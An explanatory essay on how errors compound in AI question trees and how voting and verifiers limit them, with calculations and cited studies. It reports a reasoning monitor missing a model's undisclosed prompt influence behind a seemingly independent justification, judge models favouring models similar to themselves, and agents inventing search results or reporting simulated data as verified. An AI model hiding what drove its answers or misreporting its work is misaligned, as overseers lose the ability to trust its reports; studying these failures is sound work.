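OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which a second model read Astra's reasoning and tried to answer questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced it. Although nobody had told Astra to hide anything, this monitor did worse with Astra than with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning.

Most of the difference arose because Astra wrote less, sometimes almost nothing, and the difference mostly disappeared when it reasoned at length. But in a test on health questions involving a patient's opinion, OpenAI's change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification. The same problem appeared in the nursing example, with a much weaker model. Astra's final answers in the health test mentioned the change more often than Sol's did, so a monitor that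 reads only the reasoning can miss an acknowledgment that appears in the answer.

OpenAI also found that Astra can do far more than earlier models without any written reasoning. In a question tree, a model is most likely to skip written reasoning on small sub-questions, so a reviewer may have only the sub-answer to check. That is enough for a date or a sum, but not for a judgment such as which of two risks is worse.

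A capable recomposer may not need the sub-answers either. A 2026 model can probably recall when The Shins formed, and could answer the whole question before reading the tree. The 2023 scores may overstate how much a current model would rely on its sub-answers for questions like these. A new test would have to use questions that the model can't answer without the sub-answers, and replace individual sub-answers to see whether the conclusion changes.

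Future models may write out even less of their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's use of looped Transformers in Astra had alarmed several AI safety experts. This design repeats some of the network's internal processing before it produces text, and the experts feared that other companies would extend the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning. A question tree would still leave some record, because isolated answerers receive and return only text. Reviewers could read and alter that text even if they couldn't see how the model produced it.

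## How do wrong sub-answers affect the final answer?

Small error rates compound quickly when the final answer depends on every sub-answer. If answerers are right 98 per cent of the time and recomposers 99 per cent, a tree with nine questions at the bottom gives the right final answer only about 80 per cent of the time. Accuracy can be higher in real systems because some mistakes don't change the conclusion and a recomposer may catch others. But some models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, and facts can get lost as answers are combined, even if nobody writes anything false, so accuracy can also be lower.

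### The multiplication rule

Suppose a recomposer adds up the construction, maintenance and disruption costs of a new transit system. Unless mistakes cancel out, the total is right only if all three figures are right. If each figure is right 98 per cent of the time and mistakes are independent, all three are right 94.1 per cent of the time (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98). If the recomposer also adds correctly only 99 per cent of the time, the total is right 93.2 per cent of the time.

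In a deeper tree, each of the three figures comes from combining three others, so the same calculation applies again at every level:

```
r(0) = p
r(d) = c × r(d − 1)^b
```

Here r(d) is the chance that a tree of depth d gives the right answer, b is the number of sub-questions under each question, p is the chance that a bottom-level answer is right, and c is the chance that a recomposer given correct sub-answers combines them correctly. In the example, r(2) is 0.99 × 0.932³ = 0.80. This equals 0.98⁹ × 0.99⁴, the chance that all nine bottom-level answers and all four combining steps are right.

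Independence is a strong assumption when one model fills every role. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives two limits that hold without it. By the union bound, the chance that at least one step fails is at most the sum of the steps' separate chances of failing. For the depth-2 tree that sum is 9 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 22 per cent, so the lower limit is 78 per cent: the final answer is right at least that often. The upper limit is the reliability of the weakest step, here 98 per cent.

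| Depth | Bottom answers | Combining steps | Right, if errors are independent | Right at least, whatever the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 93% | 93% |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 80% | 78% |
| 3 | 27 | 13 | 51% | 33% |
| 4 | 81 | 40 | 13% | 0% |

Correlated errors can make the final answer more reliable, although they make voting less so. A model that got every sub-answer wrong on 2 per cent of topics and every sub-answer right on the rest would give the right final answer 98 per cent of the time at any depth, because its mistakes would all fall in the same few trees. At depth 4, the accuracy of the final answer could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent, and testing sub-answers one at a time can't narrow that range.

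If errors are independent, a final accuracy of 95 per cent requires bottom-level answers to be right 99.4 per cent of the time at depth 2 and 99.94 per cent at depth 4, even with perfect recomposers.

### When a wrong sub-answer does no harm

Many wrong sub-answers don't make the final answer wrong, although under the rule, any mistake does. In the question about whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the correct dates are 1996 and 2004. An answerer could give any year up to 2003 for The Shins and the final answer would still be right.

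A correct sub-answer can also make up for a wrong one, but this depends on the case. Suppose a lender asks whether an applicant has missed any loan payments in five years, and the tree has one sub-question for each year. If the applicant missed payments in two years, the final answer is wrong only if the answerers for both years overlook them. At a 2 per cent error rate, that happens once in 2,500 cases, assuming the errors are independent and nobody invents a missed payment. But if the applicant never missed a payment, a single false report makes the final answer wrong, and all five answerers are right only about 90 per cent of the time.

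A recomposer may also notice that two sub-answers conflict. If each recomposer finds and corrects a share q of the wrong sub-answers it receives, the formula becomes:

```
r(d) = c × (1 − (1 − q) × (1 − r(d − 1)))^b
```

If recomposers catch half of the errors in sub-answers (q = 0.5), the depth-2 tree is right 93 per cent of the time instead of 80. Accuracy still falls as the tree gets deeper, because each question has three sub-answers that could be wrong and half the errors get through. In very deep trees it levels off at about 23 per cent, or at about 97.6 per cent if recomposers catch 80 per cent of the errors.

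Correcting wrong sub-answers would be hard from contradictions alone. Rong He points out in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) that agents in a tree work on different sub-tasks, so one agent's answer can't serve as a backup for another's. Two sub-answers can conflict only if they overlap, as two of the answers about creatine did. A recomposer that notices a conflict still has to find out which answer is wrong.

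### Four places where an error can start

The mistakes discussed so far have been wrong sub-answers or errors in combining them. Two other kinds are possible in an office task described in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), where an agent must review a company's software subscriptions and recommend which to renew, renegotiate or cancel.

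- The split can be bad. The agent converts every contract to a monthly cost, which makes them easy to compare but hides the fact that one annual contract renews automatically next week.
- A sub-answer can be wrong, for instance if an answerer reads an annual price as a monthly one.
- A fact can get lost between levels. The agent notices that programs, using service accounts, account for most of a tool's activity, but it passes on only the human logins. A heavily used tool then looks dormant.
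- The recombination can be bad. A recomposer might know that a tool is cheap and rarely used, and also that another tool depends on it, yet still recommend cancelling it to save money.

A reviewer who checks each sub-answer against its own question will reliably find only the misread price, because the monthly costs and the count of human logins may all be correct. The reviewer would also need to know what the original question was for to find the bad split, and to look at the usage data again to find the lost fact.

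The tree formula has no term for a bad split. If each of the four splits in the depth-2 example also had a 2 per cent chance of leaving out something essential, the final accuracy would fall from 80 to 74 per cent.

Rong He tried to measure how much information is lost between levels of a tree, using records of AI research agents. In 550 cases where a search returned a single result, the agent's next message or action mentioned that result 57 per cent of the time. Some of the ignored results were useless, so the remaining 43 per cent were not all errors. But each level of a tree is another chance to drop a fact, and an answer that leaves out a necessary fact can look as sound as a complete one.

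The same preprint estimates that agents misunderstand about one in sixteen of the instructions they receive from other agents. At that rate, all twelve sub-questions in the depth-2 tree would be understood only 47 per cent of the time. That is probably too pessimistic. The estimate comes from 1,012 benchmark runs and depends largely on one system, whose failing runs may have produced extra messages. An agent that partly misunderstands its instructions may also still return something useful.

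### Mistakes in a long chain

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, traced errors through multiplication, logic puzzles and a number-selection problem. They used GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, which were weak at such tasks: GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59 per cent of the time. The team compared every intermediate value with the correct one and sorted the mistakes into three kinds. The sum 7 × 49 = 63 + 280 = 343 can illustrate them:

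- In a local error, the model works from correct values but gets the step wrong, such as 7 × 9 = 64.
- In a propagation error, it does the step properly with a wrong value, so 64 + 280 = 344.
- In a restoration error, a faulty step produces the right value anyway, such as 64 + 280 = 343.

Propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones, and the share of fully correct values fell towards zero in the later steps. Both results fit the multiplication rule. But when the models multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit one, 82.3 per cent of their correct final answers followed at least one mistake in the working. Dziri and colleagues suspect that the models had seen many such multiplications, with their answers, in their training data. If so, the final answers did not depend on the written steps.

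They also proved a limit for chains in which a model occasionally recovers from a mistake by luck. If the model makes a new mistake in a share e of steps and recovers from an old one in at most a share k, its accuracy over a very long chain settles at no more than k / (k + e). With 2 per cent new mistakes and 1 per cent lucky recoveries, the limit is one-third, whereas the plain multiplication rule would give zero.

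More recent models can follow far longer chains. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total. The models had all the information they needed and didn't have to plan anything. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the multiplication rule implies that it can complete about ln(s) / ln(p) steps before its chance of having made no mistake falls below s. If s is one half, that is 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9 per cent.

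If each question in a tree has three sub-questions, every extra level roughly triples the number of steps. A tenfold gain in steps like this therefore allows only about two more levels.

The models that answered without reasoning first did much worse than a constant error rate would predict. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this part of the test, was almost perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns it was more likely than not to have made a mistake. To find out why, the team edited the conversation history to make a chosen share of the model's earlier totals wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the model properly updated the previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

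More errors in the earlier answers led to more new mistakes. Larger models handled long conversations better but still did worse after seeing their own errors, and asking models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem. Removing the earlier history and reasoning before each answer both helped. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong.

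GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn and get the total right at least 80 per cent of the time. The next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432. If the multiplication rule held, GPT-5 would make about one mistake every 10,000 steps. But these additions don't have to happen in order, and real sub-questions are harder than looking up a number. Still, the result suggests that a constant error rate is a better approximation for models that reason before answering than for models that answer immediately.

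### Rewriting an answer many times

Most answers sent up a tree of sub-questions are text, and their meaning can change a little at a time, unlike a running total, which is either right or wrong. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate short English documents into another language and back 100 times. In one news report, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a passing car. The story was nearly intact after two rounds, but after ten, a bus had received the fine. After fifty, the bus was receiving compensation because a rock had hit it, and the story also included an explosion.

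The team used the method from *FActScore* to check each text fact by fact against the original. On news articles, Llama 3.1 8B lost facts about four and a half times as fast when translating through Thai as through French. Stricter prompts and less random output settings slowed the loss. Using two different models in the same chain did not reliably slow it, and for French the mixture did worse than either model alone.

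Both main models were small ones from 2023 and 2024, and no realistic question tree has 100 levels. In a tree of depth 3, a sub-answer passes through only three recomposers, so the first few rounds are the closer comparison. The changes in those rounds were small, but damage worth £50,000 had already become damage worth "up to" £50,000. Such a change makes an answer wrong only if the question above it in the tree depends on the exact amount, and a multiplication formula doesn't account for that.

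### Do teams of agents multiply errors?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Teams and single agents had the same overall limit on reasoning rounds. In independent teams, each agent worked alone and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In centralised teams, a coordinator assigned the work and checked the results, which is closer to a question tree with a recomposer that checks the sub-answers.

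Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from the text the agents produced, how much extra work coordination failures caused. When the study compared failure rates directly, the teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites the larger figures in support of a theorem that n agents, working on separate sub-tasks with nobody checking them, are at most n times as likely to fail as a single agent. The figures are poor support because they measure extra work rather than failed tasks. If 17.2 did measure the increase in failures, the theorem would also require a team of at least 18 agents.

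The average failure rates conceal large differences between tasks:

| Task | Arrangement | Average score | Failures, compared with a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | Single agent | 34.9% | 1 |
| Financial analysis | Centralised team | 63.1% | 0.57 |
| Planning in Minecraft | Single agent | 56.8% | 1 |
| Planning in Minecraft | Centralised team | 28.2% | 1.66 |
| Planning in Minecraft | Independent team | 17.0% | 1.92 |

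The financial result shows that adding agents does not always increase errors. The theorem assumes that each team member has the same error rate as an agent doing the whole task, but the purpose of splitting a task is to make the sub-tasks easier. Splitting apparently did this in financial analysis, because the agents could look into different sources at the same time.

The planning result isn't good evidence for the multiplication rule either. A single agent could build a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to craft. The team used up its budget on messages, so the bad split caused the failure without any agent having to give a wrong sub-answer. The ratio also couldn't have been much higher, because single agents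 already failed 43 per cent of the time, and a team that always failed would have failed only 2.3 times as often.

### Errors that nobody stops

Wang and colleagues had Claude read the full records of 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems to find out where errors begin. The original error typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through a run and passed through about five recorded steps before the failure became visible. In 42 per cent of runs, the original error was a wrong decision by an agent that had enough information. In another 26 per cent, an agent made something up, such as the result of a search it had never run.

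A recomposer that looked for contradictions would often have found one. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 41 of these, an agent had the evidence but never mentioned it. In 19 more, an agent acknowledged the evidence but continued anyway. One agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

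An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents usually changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it, so the same problem came back in another form. In 34 runs, a second, unrelated error also contributed to the failure, so correcting the first might not have been enough.

The q in the tree formula can't be estimated from these figures, because the sample contains only failures and excludes any run in which an agent caught the error and went on to succeed. Claude also made all the judgments, and Wang and colleagues did not measure how often human annotators would agree with them. In the 88 runs where people had already marked the decisive mistake, the step Claude chose as the origin was within one step of that mistake 59 per cent of the time. Some disagreement is to be expected, because a decisive mistake may be based on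 an earlier wrong belief.

### What isolation keeps out

In a shared conversation, one agent's mistake is visible to all the others. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted a false statement in the first agent's instructions and counted how many agents adopted it. In chains, the error passed from one agent to the next. In the paper's model, repeated exposure to an error makes an agent more likely to adopt it. If one exposure had a 30 per cent chance of convincing an agent, three independent exposures would have a 66 per cent chance.

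Isolated answerers can't pick up errors from neighbouring branches. Most of an answerer's own false starts don't reach the recomposer either. In the recursive models that Yang and colleagues describe, a sub-call returns only its answer, and the system discards the reasoning behind it. If an answerer looks up the wrong band, corrects the mistake and returns the right date, the recomposer receives only the right date. This helps because models that answer directly make more mistakes when their context contains their earlier ones.

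Rong He makes the stronger claim that giving the top agent fewer items to read protects the final answer, because only that agent's context lasts for the whole task. Suppose each of 100 findings has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong. An agent that reads them all has a 13 per cent chance of reading no errors. If ten assistants each summarise ten findings, the top agent reads ten summaries, and by Rong He's formula its chance of reading no errors is 82 per cent.

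That calculation gives a summary of ten findings the same 2 per cent error rate as a single finding. If one wrong finding makes a whole summary wrong, each summary is right only 82 per cent of the time, and the chance that all ten summaries are right is again 13 per cent. Isolation improves the result only to the extent that errors stay in the lower contexts, so it doesn't help when an assistant returns a wrong answer. Rong He also concedes that treating any error in the top agent's context as fatal is too harsh.

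Isolation also doesn't protect against errors passed down from higher levels. A false assumption in a sub-question reaches every branch below it, and the answerers can't compare it with the original question. In 10 of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, a manager gave its team a garbled or substituted task, so the agents that did the work never saw the real question. The recomposer may not be able to spot such a mix-up from the replies. In the basic version of Yang and colleagues' design, the calling model keeps the answer to a sub-question but not the sub-question itself. They also describe a variant that keeps both, which would at least let the recomposer check that the answer matches the question.

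## Can voting and checking stop errors from spreading?

Voting and checking can stop errors from spreading if the voters and checkers make different mistakes. In 2025, a system that took a vote on every move solved a puzzle of more than a million steps without an error. But each step of that puzzle had one right answer, and the researchers gave the system the method for solving it. On other questions, models from different companies often give the same wrong answer, and extra votes can't correct a mistake that most voters share.

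### Reliability amplification

Christiano recognised in 2016 that amplification could make a model less reliable while making it more capable, because a person who consults many copies has many chances to receive a bad answer. He proposed pairing amplification with reliability amplification, which combines several copies into a system that fails less often than one copy.

In Christiano's simplest version, three copies discuss a question and each proposes an answer. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among the most approved. Suppose each copy independently has a 1 per cent chance of being bad, which can include actively trying to cause harm. At least two of the three will be bad about 0.03 per cent of the time, and Christiano counts those cases as failures. Exactly one will be bad 2.9 per cent of the time. If the system simply picked a proposal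 at random, it would fail 1 per cent of the time, no better than a single copy. The improvement therefore depends on whether the two good copies can recognise a good proposal. If a lone bad copy's proposal wins only one time in ten, the failure rate falls to about 0.3 per cent.

The failure rate also has to start low for voting to work. Suppose each round of amplification makes failures ten times as likely, and a vote among three copies then fails only when at least two of them fail. If the failure rate starts at 1 per cent, amplification raises it to 10 per cent and voting lowers it only to 2.8 per cent, so it gets worse every round. A rate that starts at 0.1 per cent rises to 1 per cent and then falls to 0.03 per cent.

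A computer can guard against faults by running a calculation three times and keeping the majority result, because only one result is right. But Christiano pointed out that a question may have many good answers. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy of the model picks at random, the copies will rarely agree. Voting can't bring the failure rate below 1 per cent unless the copies can tell good answers from bad. On long tasks, three copies may have three sensible plans, and once the group takes the first step of one plan, only the copy that thought of it knows how to continue. The copies also need similar abilities, because a bad copy that is much more capable could win the discussion. If they must also argue about each other's proposals, they have less time to think about the question.

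Some questions may cause nearly every copy to fail, and voting makes a wrong answer to those questions more likely. If each copy is right only 40 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question, a majority of five is right 32 per cent of the time. Christiano treats such questions as a separate problem, which he calls security amplification.

### Five votes and a shared mistake

Suppose five copies answer a question independently and each is right 90 per cent of the time. The majority is right if five, four or three of them are right:

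```
0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² = 0.590 + 0.328 + 0.073 = 0.991
```

The majority is therefore right 99.1 per cent of the time. Now suppose that on 5 per cent of questions every copy gives the same wrong answer, perhaps because they all learned the same false fact. If average accuracy is still 90 per cent, each copy must be right 94.7 per cent of the time on the other questions. Voting removes nearly all the errors on those other questions but none of the shared ones, so the majority is wrong 5.1 per cent of the time overall.

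| Copies | Majority wrong, if mistakes are independent | Majority wrong, if copies share a mistake on 5% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 5.0% |

Researchers often summarise this effect as an effective number of votes, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of copies and ρ is the average correlation between two copies' errors. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition maths, gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which count as 2.6 independent attempts. At that correlation, the effective number can't exceed 3.3, however many attempts are made.

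The effective number measures how much the vote share varies, not how often the majority is right. For yes-or-no questions, Aksu proves that as the number of copies grows, the majority ends up wrong on exactly the questions where each copy is more likely to be wrong than right. Copies that are right 99 per cent of the time on easy questions and 60 per cent on hard ones have correlated errors, because they all do worse on the hard ones. With enough copies, the majority would still get both kinds right.

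### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the most striking success for voting. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). In earlier tests, leading reasoning models that had to write out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate then fell to zero as disks were added.

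The system, called MAKER, makes a separate set of model calls for every move. Each call receives the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move, but no earlier history. It returns the next move and the resulting position. The strategy alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

MAKER keeps asking for replies until one has three more votes than any other. In the worst case, every wrong reply is identical. If each reply is right with probability p and the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right reply then wins with probability

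```
1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)
```

If p is 99 per cent, a lead of three gives a 34 per cent chance of completing all the moves without an error, and a lead of four gives a 99 per cent chance. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only a few more votes per step. The formula assumes accuracy is the same on every step and replies to the same step are independent.

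MAKER also discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asked again instead of repairing it. In the team's tests, about one in ten replies longer than roughly 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in 1,000 shorter replies. Long replies were rare, so discarding them barely changed average accuracy. The main benefit was fewer shared errors. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on only one or two of the million steps. Both were wrong much more often when the team kept long replies and repaired badly formatted ones.

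GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering, got every move right. Getting three replies per step took more than 3.1 million calls, and the few steps that needed extra votes added almost nothing to the cost. Meyerson and colleagues estimated that using this model saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models they considered. Some of those were reasoning models, which cost more per call but were not much more accurate on a single move.

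Splitting the task into single-move calls also saved money. A call that covers 1,000 moves produces a correct vote only if every move is right, which happens about once in 23,000 attempts at 99 per cent accuracy per move. By the team's cost formula, calls that long would cost more than 10,000 times as much as single-move calls for the same overall reliability.

Move 10,241 took 18 votes. The right choice was to move disk 2, but in some replies the model read the wrong end of a list as the top of a peg and moved disk 13 onto it, which was illegal. Two of these replies gave different resulting positions. Votes had to match in both the move and the position, so the same mistake counted as two separate answers. The right answer's lead over each of them kept growing as the team drew more samples, but a vote on the move alone would have been closer.

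### What the puzzle made easy

Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight (finding a plan) from execution (carrying it out), and they tested only execution. They put the strategy in every prompt and decided in advance what counted as a step. In a question tree, the decomposer has to work out how to split the question, and voting on the sub-answers can't fix a bad split. For example, five answerers could all work out the correct monthly cost of a software contract even if no sub-question covers its renewal date.

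The puzzle also made the work easy to hand over, because three short lists of numbers described the position completely. In Ought's programming relay, by contrast, players sometimes had to read ten pages of notes and still didn't know what to do next.

Most importantly, every move had a single right answer, so the system could count identical replies. Two good answers to "What are the main risks of this transit design?" would almost never match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a model could decide which replies mean the same thing, but that model's mistakes would affect the count. A short program could also have solved the puzzle or rejected the illegal move at step 10,241. The team acknowledges that code can solve the puzzle but defends it as a test of whether models can carry out very long tasks reliably.

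A smaller experiment in the same paper let the system choose its own splits. To multiply two large numbers, a model proposed several ways to divide the problem into two simpler ones, and other calls voted for one of the proposals. The system also took votes on the answers to the smallest problems and on the combined results. With enough votes, it solved all the five-digit multiplications in the test and 95 per cent of the six-digit ones. Choosing among proposals doesn't require identical replies, so this kind of vote could also work for open questions if the voters can recognise a good proposal. Multiplication is a weak test of that ability, because any valid split leads to the same product.

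### Do different models make different mistakes?

Before the full Hanoi run, the team tested GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 random steps, and it got no step wrong both times. Repeating a question is much less useful on other tasks. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 yes-or-no verdicts from 28 models on whether evidence supported a claim, whether a maths solution or a program was correct, and whether an answer was true or a common misconception.

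Li and Hai assume that each model gives a case a hidden score and approves it if the score passes a cut-off. They estimate the correlation between two models' scores, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. When they asked the same model again, the median correlation was 1.00, and a majority vote of three such replies was hardly better than a single reply. Between open-weight models from different families, the correlation averaged about 0.6.

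In the simplest version of their model, the error rate of an unlimited majority is

```
Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)
```

where p is the accuracy of one model, ρ is the correlation, and Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. If p is 80 per cent and ρ is 0.6, the majority is still wrong 14 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for one model. Voting helps in this case, but most of the errors remain.

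Wrong votes do less damage if they are spread over several wrong answers, because the right answer can then win with less than half the votes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same option when both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if they had been picking among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another, it was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

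Pairs of models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from errors in the tests, because if the answer key is wrong, accurate models will all choose the same "wrong" option. The measure also leaves out how often both models are wrong, which is needed to predict the result of a vote.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models' mistakes are. Like kappa, their measure corrects for chance agreement, which is how often two independent models with the same accuracies as the real ones would agree. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Across 130 models, the more accurate ones again made more similar mistakes, even in comparisons limited to models from different developers.

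Most of the models in these two studies date from 2024 or earlier, but newer studies also report shared mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. The paper attributes this to correlated errors, although including weak models would also lower the vote's score.

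For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. If each question had four options, 15 independent random guessers would include a right answer 98.7 per cent of the time, so the figure would be weak support for the paper's conclusion that the group collectively knew the answers.

Models' errors overlap similarly when they estimate numbers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on rough estimates of unknown quantities and found that errors from different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 estimates from different models were worth about 1.65 independent ones.

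It's hard to make the errors more independent. *Model Capability Dominates* reports that giving each attempt a different strategy, such as working backwards, did not solve the problem in competition maths. Using models from different families isn't a dependable solution either. Li and Hai found no clear effect of family on shared errors in bad cases after adjusting for ability and task, and the study of numerical estimates found no clear difference between families. But *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that errors in mixed committees were independent enough for voting to be effective. Anyone building a question tree would therefore have to measure how much errors overlap on their own kind of question.

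The number of votes required for approval also matters, since an overseer may care more about false acceptances than false rejections. If three models each approve a wrong answer 20 per cent of the time, requiring all three to approve reduces this to 0.8 per cent when their errors are independent, but leaves it at 20 per cent when they are identical. Li and Hai used half of their questions to choose the number of approvals for each committee, based on how heavily each kind of mistake was weighted. On the other half, this reduced the weighted total of mistakes by about 16 per cent compared with a simple majority. More than four-fifths of the reduction was possible without information about correlations.

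### What a verifier adds

A verifier can help even when every copy gives the same answer, because it checks the answer itself instead of counting how many copies gave it. Suppose an answerer is right 80 per cent of the time, and the verifier accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 15 per cent of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the verifier accepts 72 of the 80 right ones and 3 of the 20 wrong ones, so 96 per cent of the accepted answers are right.

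The general rule uses odds, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one:

```
odds after acceptance = odds before × (true-acceptance rate / false-acceptance rate)
```

In the example, the odds start at 4 to 1. Aksu uses Bayes' rule to multiply them by the ratio of the acceptance rates, 0.90 / 0.15 = 6, which gives 24 to 1. A second verifier with the same rates would raise the odds to 144 to 1, a probability of 99.3 per cent, if its errors were independent of the first one's.

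Good verifiers can require far fewer model calls than voting. In Aksu's example, an answerer is right 55 per cent of the time and each verifier multiplies the odds of a correct answer by four. Five independent verifiers raise the accuracy of accepted answers to 99.9 per cent, using a few dozen calls, including repeated attempts. Aksu estimates that independent voting would need about 1,400 copies to do the same. These are calculations, and they don't show that any real model verifies this well.

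In a question tree, checking every step can prevent small errors from accumulating. The earlier tree with nine bottom-level answers and four combining steps was right about 80 per cent of the time. If a verifier with a ratio of 6 checked all 13 steps and the system replaced each rejected answer until one passed, the final answer would be right at least 96 per cent of the time. With two independent verifiers, it would be right at least 99 per cent of the time.

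These figures assume that the verifier is no more likely to accept the answerer's wrong answers than other wrong answers. The assumption fails if the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose the verifier accepts 15 per cent of wrong answers in general but 60 per cent of this answerer's. The ratio falls from 6 to 1.5. Out of 100 answers, the verifier now accepts 12 wrong ones instead of 3, so only 86 per cent of the accepted answers are right instead of 96. A second check by the same model may add nothing, because it's likely to accept the same 12 wrong answers again.

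Goel and colleagues found this kind of bias in nine judge models, which marked written answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, the largest Qwen2.5 judge marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen2.5 model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a large Llama model's, though the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, with 51 per cent against 41. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. That would be a problem for an overseer who uses an older, trusted model to check a more capable one.

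Repeated attempts can also defeat a verifier. Suppose an answerer always gets a certain question wrong, and the verifier has an independent 15 per cent chance of accepting each attempt. After ten attempts, there is an 80 per cent chance that the verifier has accepted a wrong answer. A system can limit the number of attempts and then report that it has no answer, but the recomposer must be able to handle a missing answer.

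A verifier can also examine the reasoning behind an answer. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) argues for this because a shared bias can lead many models to the same wrong answer. The verifier could then choose one model's sound argument over the majority's mistake, but only if it doesn't share the bias.

### Checking claim by claim

In 2023, Ought applied this kind of checking to summaries of academic papers and called it factored verification. A model checks each claim in a summary separately against the source, much as *FActScore* did with biographies.

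Suppose a summary contains ten claims, and a verifier accepts 95 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones. If the verifier's errors are independent and the summary must pass on every claim, a summary with one false claim passes 13 per cent of the time. But a summary with no false claims passes only 60 per cent of the time, because the verifier has ten chances to reject a true claim. It's therefore more practical to send back only the rejected claims, and a person can look at those first.

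Checkers that see only one claim and a short passage may also make the same mistake because they all lack the same context. For example, five different models that saw only the quotes about "rich kids" in Ought's film-review trial could all wrongly conclude that the activists were teenagers, even if the models were trained independently. More votes wouldn't help, but giving one of the models the whole review might.

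## What happens when a model is trained on answers built from its own sub-answers?

The model can learn to answer harder questions, but it also learns any mistakes that remain after the sub-answers are combined. In 2018, OpenAI trained small models this way on five kinds of puzzle, and they learned almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers. A later attempt to summarize whole books produced a few good summaries, but most were clearly worse than those people wrote. More recent experiments suggest that a model's unwanted behaviors usually fade or stay level when a fresh model is trained to imitate its output, but can grow when developers keep training the same model to prefer its own latest answers.

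Suppose a model is working out which software subscriptions a company should renew, and an answerer reads an annual price as a monthly one. In a single run, the mistake spoils one recommendation, and a reviewer who spots the mistake can correct it. In iterated amplification, the recommendation becomes a training example, and the model learns to give it in one step, with no sub-answers to check. In the next round, that recommendation may be a sub-answer to a larger question about the company's budget.

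Further training can also remove mistakes, because each round builds new training answers from the model's current sub-answers. If the model gets better at reading prices, the recommendations built from those prices improve too. The danger is a mistake that nothing outside this loop corrects, especially one that makes itself more likely to recur in later training answers.

### Puzzles with known answers

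Christiano and colleagues gave a model a set of facts and asked questions about them. In one puzzle, a table showed where each of 64 items moves in a shuffle, and the model had to say where an item would be after, for example, 13 identical shuffles. In the other puzzles, the model had to work through a chain of definitions, add up the values that matched a pattern, find the shortest route through a network, or find the label attached to one part of a network.

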